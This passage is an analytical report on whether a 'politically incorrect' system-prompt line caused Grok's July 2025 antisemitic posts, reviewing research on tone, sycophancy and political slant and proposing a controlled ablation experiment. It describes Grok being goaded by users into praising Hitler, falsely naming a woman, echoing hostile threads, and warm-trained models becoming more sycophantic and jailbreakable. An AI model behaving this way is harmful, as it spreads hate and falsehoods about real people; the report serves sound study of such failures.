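The passages that most activate a latent can also be a poor guide to what it does. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small models on artificial languages and found a latent that was active only on adjectives. Setting it to values across its range had essentially no effect on the proportion of adjectives the model produced. Steering with the provocative latent did change the model's replies, but they became violent rhetoric, which differs somewhat from the political arguments in the web passages that most activate it.

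### Political slant and truthfulness

A phrase like "politically incorrect" also often suggests right-leaning opinions. If a model associated truth with left-leaning opinions, the phrase could make its replies less accurate.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found an association of this kind between truth and left-leaning politics in reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. They trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets to prefer true answers to false ones. The datasets covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored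 higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size.

At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and Fulay and colleagues removed that material before training. They also trained a simple model on only short sequences of words to check whether false answers and right-leaning statements merely shared a style. Style could explain the political slant for the dataset of everyday facts, but not for the other three. The slant was strongest on topics such as climate and labour unions, and reversed on taxes.

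One possible reason is that pretraining text often connects scientific claims with one side of a political dispute. But the models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have worded one side better. More importantly, the experiment shows that training for truth can change a model's political preferences, but not that making a model more right-leaning would make it less truthful. Ong and colleagues found that side effects often depend on which behaviour is changed.

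In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined how a language model represents political slant before and after post-training. She trained a probe on the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, using its activations on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, to find a direction that separated Republicans from Democrats. She then scored 84 prompts in both the base and instruction-trained versions. The scores spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the instruction-trained one. The base model's scores are harder to interpret because the probe was trained on the other version, but the text the two versions generated also differed. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the Foundation's voice, while the instruction-trained model described it as a conservative think tank.

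Steering with latents for attacks on President Biden or for progressive advocacy made the base model's text partisan, but the instruction-trained model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training severed the link between partisan features and the output without removing the features. "Severed" seems too strong, because she also reports earlier research in which steering the instruction-trained model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some issues and made it fabricate political authorities.

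The fabricated sources give some support to premise 4, since the model invented them when it was steered along a political direction. But Tam mentions them only briefly, without saying how often this happened, and strong steering in other directions might also have led the model to invent things. Her findings also may not apply to Grok, because she expects its internal arrangement to differ from Llama's, given that xAI designed Grok to have a distinctive editorial voice.

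One of Tam's latents also illustrates how style and politics can be confused. It contributed more than any other latent to the instruction-trained model's partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts, and it pointed in the Republican direction. The tweets that activated it most covered many subjects but shared a format of numbered points and formal citations. Republicans had apparently used this format more often in the tweets, so a model that wrote tidy lists scored as slightly Republican.

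### Warm, cold and provocative styles

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that tone can affect accuracy. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or accuracy, then trained five models on the results. The models then answered questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Training for warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

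The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but the average increase in errors fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

The researchers expected this result because people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they want to seem kind, so warm wording and accommodating behaviour should occur together in human writing. If this is why accuracy fell, the mechanism is the same as in the report's proposed explanation for "politically incorrect", but with a different tone. However, the researchers did not test the cause, and they suggest that human raters who reward warmth over correctness may also contribute.

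If warm wording makes a model more accommodating, blunt wording might make it less so. To check that training itself was not causing the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) similarly found that, in nine of 13 models, more agreeable personas more often told users what they wanted to hear. Asking a model to be blunt therefore probably does little harm to its accuracy and may help when users are wrong.

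Warm system prompts had weaker and less consistent effects than warm training. They still reduced performance by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated wrong beliefs, so an instruction about tone can affect accuracy without changing a model's weights.

The results also depend on the type of test. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals. But Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training for warmth makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They also paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies in the training data to test whether the harm comes from warmth itself or from how developers construct the examples.

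None of these experiments prompted a model for taboo claims. The cold style is the closest comparison, but it is emotionally neutral, whereas "politically incorrect" often introduces remarks meant to provoke. A model could become more likely both to contradict users and to repeat provocative falsehoods. The first change would improve accuracy and the second would reduce it, so an average over all questions might show no difference.

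Any loss of accuracy might also be limited to certain subjects. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that after a conversation about chakras, which are energy centres in some Indian religions, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A similar test of "politically incorrect" would need factual questions about ethnic groups, crime and public health as well as ordinary trivia. The questions should cover both truths that people find offensive and offensive claims that are false. If the phrase makes a model more candid, the model should acknowledge more of the offensive truths without accepting more of the falsehoods. If premise 4 is right, it should accept more of the offensive falsehoods than it does under a neutral paraphrase.

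## What caused Grok's posts in July 2025

Premise 5 is that a phrase like "politically incorrect" made Grok more hostile and less accurate in the best-known case, its July 2025 posts. This may be false even if such phrases can have that effect on chatbots. Testing it requires knowing which instructions Grok had when it wrote the posts, what else was in its input, and what xAI changed when the posts stopped.

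### From the announcement to the apology

On Friday 4 July 2025, Elon Musk announced on X that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday 6 July, xAI updated the system prompt to permit well-substantiated politically incorrect claims and to tell Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Musk's announcement came two days before this known prompt change, so he may have been referring to something else, such as a change to the model itself.

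Outsiders could read the new lines because xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It began this after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed those replies on an unauthorised change to the prompt. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) linked the latest prompt to complaints about Grok's politics.

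The antisemitic posts drew wide attention that day. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had welcomed the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok wrote that a screenshot from a video showed the account's owner, then commented on her surname with "every damn time", a phrase that antisemitic users attach to Jewish names. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. It also praised Hitler, described the methods of the Holocaust as effective, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It later claimed that the name was satire.

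NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok, posted in 2021, and the woman in it seemed to have no connection with the account Grok had named. Grok's reply was therefore false as well as abusive, and it broke the condition in the instruction under any reading of "politically incorrect".

Grok stopped giving text replies that afternoon, and xAI removed the permission from the published prompt late the same day. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The apology followed late on 11 July. Willison reproduced part of it on 12 July, so both dates appear in accounts of the incident.

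According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the problem to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly gave Grok a set of "deprecated", or discontinued, instructions. It was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific (6 p.m. Eastern) on 8 July. This is consistent with Czopek's report that Grok first disowned the posts at around 6 p.m. Eastern, though nobody outside xAI can check when the update began.

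### Which version of Grok had the permission

The seemingly contradictory reports about the permission are compatible if they describe different prompts. NPR says that xAI removed it on 8 July, when Grok 3 was the current model, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) specifies that xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt. The copy of Grok 4's prompt that simonw (2025), Simon Willison's GitHub account, posted on 11 July has the permission in its original wording. The Decoder says that xAI restored the permission on 15 July.

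The table gives the history that best fits these reports. The entries for the public account after 8 July come from The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation.

| July 2025 | Public Grok account on X | Grok 4's own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI adds the permission | Not yet released |
| 8 July | xAI removes it | Not yet released |
| 11 July | New prompt, apparently without it | Present in the original wording |
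| 13 July | No known change | Present with a stricter condition |
| 15 July | xAI restores it | No known change |

The stricter condition appears in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the prompt. It requires politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated "with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also instructs Grok to assume that X users, as well as the media, are biased. If the copy is accurate, xAI kept the phrase "politically incorrect" but seems to have decided within a week that the original condition was too loose and that Grok relied too much on X posts.

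### The case for and against the permission

Many people blamed the permission as soon as they noticed that xAI had deleted it. A news report reposted as *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who suggested that the line may have caused Grok to "become Nazi 4Chan". His suggestion is close to the explanation in premises 1 to 4, and 4chan is the site with the "Politically Incorrect" board. Alex Mahadevan, who studies AI at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how chatbots respond. He said that if developers "turn the dial for politically incorrect", they will get many politically incorrect posts.

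The timing supports this view, since the posts came two days after the permission and ended on the day xAI deleted it. But xAI also disabled Grok's text replies and removed the deprecated instructions around the same time, so the timing doesn't show which change stopped the posts.

The two-day gap suggests that the permission was not enough by itself. Grok answers X users all day, so if the permission had been enough, similar posts should have appeared on Sunday and Monday. An exchange that seems to predate xAI's code update did contain some warning signs. A user asked leading questions about who controls Hollywood, and Grok replied that Jewish executives dominate the major studios and that critics link this to themes some viewers find subversive. Earlier in the thread, it had called a related claim about Hollywood "substantiated" because many critics had made it.

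That reply is the best sign that the permission had some effect. Grok used the word from the condition but treated the existence of critics as evidence. The phrase "politically incorrect" may have weakened the condition, as premise 3 predicts, but the instruction to distrust the media could have had the same result. The tone was also far milder than on Tuesday, so something probably changed in between.

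The permission's return is stronger evidence that it was not enough on its own to cause the posts. Grok 4 had it at or soon after its release, and the public account apparently had it again from 15 July, but reporters described no second outbreak on the scale of 8 July after either change. The permission could still have contributed, since Grok 4 was a different model, the deprecated instructions were gone, and the condition had become stricter in at least one version. xAI also said on 8 July that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X, so the model could have kept producing abuse that users never saw.

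### The three lines that xAI blamed

xAI says it found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones affect its behaviour. It blamed three of the deprecated instructions:

- a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- a line telling it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response"
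- a line telling it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

xAI said that, besides overriding Grok's core values, these lines made it reinforce any leanings that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

In favor of this account, xAI had the model, the complete prompt and the original messages, which no outsider had. The account's 16-hour window explains why the worst posts appeared on Tuesday and not on Sunday. The instruction to match a post's tone is also consistent with replies that continued the abuse already in a thread.

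But xAI has not published the experiments, and it gave no rates of abuse, number of trials or list of the combinations it tested. The published prompts don't include the line about offending people, so outsiders must take xAI's word that it existed. The omission could be innocent, because xAI updated the public collection by hand, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025). xAI also had a reason to prefer blaming discontinued code, because blaming the permission would have made the episode the result of a deliberate and recent choice instead of a technical accident.

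Even accurate ablations might not have cleared the permission. Suppose, with invented rates of abusive replies, that it interacted with the line about offending people:

| | Without the "offend" line | With the "offend" line |
|---|---|---|
| Without the permission | 0.1% | 1% |
| With the permission | 0.5% | 8% |

Removing the "offend" line from the full prompt would cut the rate from 8% to 0.5%, and xAI could fairly call it a main culprit. But removing only the permission would cut the rate from 8% to 1%, which is nearly as large a reduction. The interaction between the two lines is

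8 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 6.6 percentage points

so most of the abuse would occur only when both lines were present. xAI's statement does not reveal whether it tested the permission in this way.

It is also unclear whether Grok had the permission in its prompt when it wrote the posts. xAI said the update had incorporated deprecated instructions, which suggests that the update added them to the current prompt. If they replaced part of that prompt instead, they may have removed the permission, which would make premise 5 false in its original form.

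If the "offend" line was the main cause, part of the explanation could still be correct. The line contains a phrase closely related to "politically incorrect" and could suggest a provocative speaker. But it has no condition about evidence, so the posts would not show that a loaded phrase can override a condition.

The "offend" line was an instruction not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, but Grok's posts attacked Jews. Even if Grok read the line correctly, as one could argue, something else must have led it to target Jews. That could have been an association learned in training or the abuse in the threads Grok was answering.

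### The posts that Grok was reading

When a user tags Grok on X, the model can draw on earlier posts in the thread and search for others, in addition to following its instructions. In its apology, xAI said that the faulty code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), citing Rolling Stone, reports that Grok had apparently absorbed a large amount of antisemitic abuse directed at the Steinberg account.

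This would explain the target of the posts even if the model had learned no link between "politically incorrect" and Jews. A model that predicts the next reply in a thread full of antisemitic remarks is more likely to produce another, unless its training or instructions prevent this. An instruction to match the tone of the thread would make it more likely still.

Users reported that Grok misbehaved only on its public account and seemed normal in its private chat tab. If both used the same model, the difference must have come from the text the model was given. The thread is an obvious candidate, but the two services may also have had different instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the permission from that of the threads.

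In a later incident, xAI said, users asked Grok 4 for its surname, and it searched the web because it didn't have one. It found the viral story about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. Willison reports that xAI responded by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Grok 4's prompt contained the "politically incorrect" permission at the time, but the search result is enough to explain this answer.

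### How often Grok matches its users' tone

For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations involving Grok on X between March and early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, the toxicity classifier that Duan and colleagues had also used. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of Grok's total, and three people read each one.

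The flagged replies usually followed a cue from the user. Some users had asked Grok to play a character, for example by requesting a translation in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg with added swearwords. In other cases, Grok matched the user's hostile or vulgar tone. One user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water. Grok swore back but also explained that heat affects the proteins in muscle.

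These examples make xAI's account more plausible because they show that Grok could copy a user's tone in ordinary use. They also suggest that this tendency did not depend entirely on the faulty update, since one insulting reply refers to events of 17 March, almost four months before the update, as that day's news. The explanation in the reply about the boiling water was still factual despite its language, so copying a user's tone need not make Grok less accurate.

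The dataset is much less informative about the posts of 8 July. Detoxify flagged no reply as a threat or as an attack on someone's identity, although Grok's worst posts that day were clearly attacks on Jews. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the most serious failures before the team could collect them. In July, they also collected only about 150 conversations per six hours, half their usual maximum. At that rate, they would have collected about 400 conversations from xAI's 16-hour window. Detoxify may also have missed some coded hostility, since "every damn time" contains no slur or obscenity.

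Nobody has published the number of replies Grok gave during those 16 hours, so the rate of abuse is unknown. If it wrote 50,000 and one in 500 was abusive, there would have been 100 abusive posts, more than enough to dominate the news, even though a typical user would have seen nothing wrong. Users were also competing to find and share the worst examples. Their screenshots may omit context, because a message to Grok can contain hidden instructions.

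### Provocation by users

On 9 July, Musk said the posts happened because Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". There is good evidence that users manipulated it. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and that other users got it to write violent sexual stories. The question that led Grok to name Hitler appeared under a post by the founder of Gab, a platform known for extremist content, and was already worded as if Jewish people were a problem to deal with.

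But provocation doesn't explain why the attempts succeeded that day. Users try to make Grok say outrageous things all the time, so a change in Grok must have contributed to the sudden outbreak. Engadget also reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. Musk's explanation is best understood as describing a weakness that something else had just made worse, and xAI gave much the same account in its later apology.

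### A change in training

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who previously worked at Twitter, doubted that the permission caused the posts. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that a shift in training was a more likely explanation, particularly since the prompt did not explicitly address Nazi statements. He would expect a developer to prevent hateful replies through post-training or a separate hate-speech detector, and said that relying on one line in a system prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He accepted that users had manipulated Grok, but did not think this fully explained the posts.

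A training change could have caused the posts. Musk announced improvements to Grok before xAI added the permission, and training a model to be less "woke" could have had broader effects, as in emergent misalignment. Grok attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", but a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its own development, so its statement isn't evidence of a training change.

The timing makes it less likely that new training was the immediate trigger. If xAI's dates are right, the outbreak began soon after a code update and ended within a day, without time for retraining. The reports that private chats were normal are also evidence against new training, provided that those chats used the same model. Messing spoke before xAI published its explanation, so judged the permission without knowing about the other three lines.

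His argument is stronger as a point about how vulnerable Grok already was. Good post-training should keep a model from praising Hitler even when its prompt tells it not to worry about giving offence. If Grok's post-training was weak, a few careless lines in its prompt could have done far more damage than in another chatbot. Training could then be a cause of the posts even if it had not changed for months.

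### What changed prompts did to Grok's politics

According to The Decoder, reporters in the New York Times tests mentioned earlier asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, under system prompts from different dates. Because the reporters could change the prompt without xAI retraining the model, these tests are better evidence of how prompts affect Grok's answers than a comparison of old posts.

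FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left by 11 July. Answers moved to the right mostly on government and the economy, and to the left mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If "politically incorrect" had simply activated everything that web text associates with it, one would expect answers on social issues to move furthest to the right.

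However, the prompt of 11 July apparently did not contain the permission. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and that this shift reversed days later. The first update was presumably the one that removed the permission, so the permission may have been pushing Grok to the right. But the reversal seems to have happened without it. The new prompt's instructions to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly were evidently enough to cause it.

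A version of Grok without these instructions, which xAI sold to businesses, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This suggests that the political slant came mainly from the prompts and not from the model's training. The comparison does not show whether the abuse also came from the prompts, because the survey questions did not come after a hostile thread and none of the answers the newspaper reported resemble the posts of 8 July.

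*Don't Change My View* describes a test for whether a prompt has changed Grok's answers at all. Kröger and Barkett asked the model the same questions several times under each of two prompts and turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. They averaged the vectors for each prompt and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages. They then shuffled the answers to each question between the two groups many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced groups at least as different as the original ones, they counted this as a change.

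*Don't Change My View* reports that, in tests on Grok 4's real prompt and altered versions of it, the method detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in the 13 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. A test this sensitive could show which lines in Grok's prompt have any effect, but not that the effect was abuse or why a particular word caused it.

### An experiment that could settle it

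To decide between these causes, researchers would need the model that answered X users on 8 July and the complete text of its prompt, including the deprecated instructions. They would also need to save the threads it answered and any search results, so that they could test every version of the prompt on the same material. They would have to switch off any hate speech filter to measure what the model writes.

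The permission and the "offend" line would each appear in the original wording, as a neutral paraphrase, or not at all. A neutral version of the "offend" line might be "You state your conclusions plainly, even if some readers will dislike them". The line about tone would be either present or absent, as would the line about replying like a human. All the combinations would make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 prompts. Testing each prompt on two versions of each thread, one with the hostile posts and one with civil posts on the same subject, would give 72 conditions.

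Raters should see the thread and the reply but not the prompt. They should judge separately whether a reply is derogatory about a group and whether its factual claims are supported, since the explanation predicts lower accuracy as well as more abuse. The table gives the main result each candidate cause predicts.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Associations of "politically incorrect" | Abuse falls when a neutral paraphrase replaces the permission |
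| The "offend" line | Abuse falls when researchers remove that line, even with the permission in place |
| Matching the tone of the thread | Abuse is common only in hostile threads, and falls without the line about tone |
| Hostile posts alone | Abuse is common in hostile threads under all 36 prompts |
| Changed training | Abuse persists under all 36 prompts, but is rarer in the model from before 4 July |

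The last row requires running the older model too. The causes may also combine, so researchers should calculate interactions, as in the invented example above, instead of looking for a single cause.

Researchers would need to generate a large number of replies. If one reply in 1,000 is abusive, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Even if 1,000 replies contained no abuse, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. Researchers could first generate many replies to each thread that had produced abuse on 8 July, then use ordinary threads to estimate how common the problem was.

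If the paraphrase reduced abuse, researchers could run the activation tests proposed earlier on these prompts to find out whether the original phrase had increased abuse by activating hostility or a provocative character.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. xAI's ablations may have covered part of it, and releasing the prompts and results would answer several of the questions above. Outsiders can run the paraphrase test on other models, but this would only show what effects the phrase can have in general.

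It is also unclear whether Grok's prompt still permits politically incorrect claims. The copies from July 2025 show that xAI kept the permission after the incident, but they don't cover later models. In March 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reported that Musk and X were promoting Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot. xAI could be pursuing that aim through the prompt, training or both.
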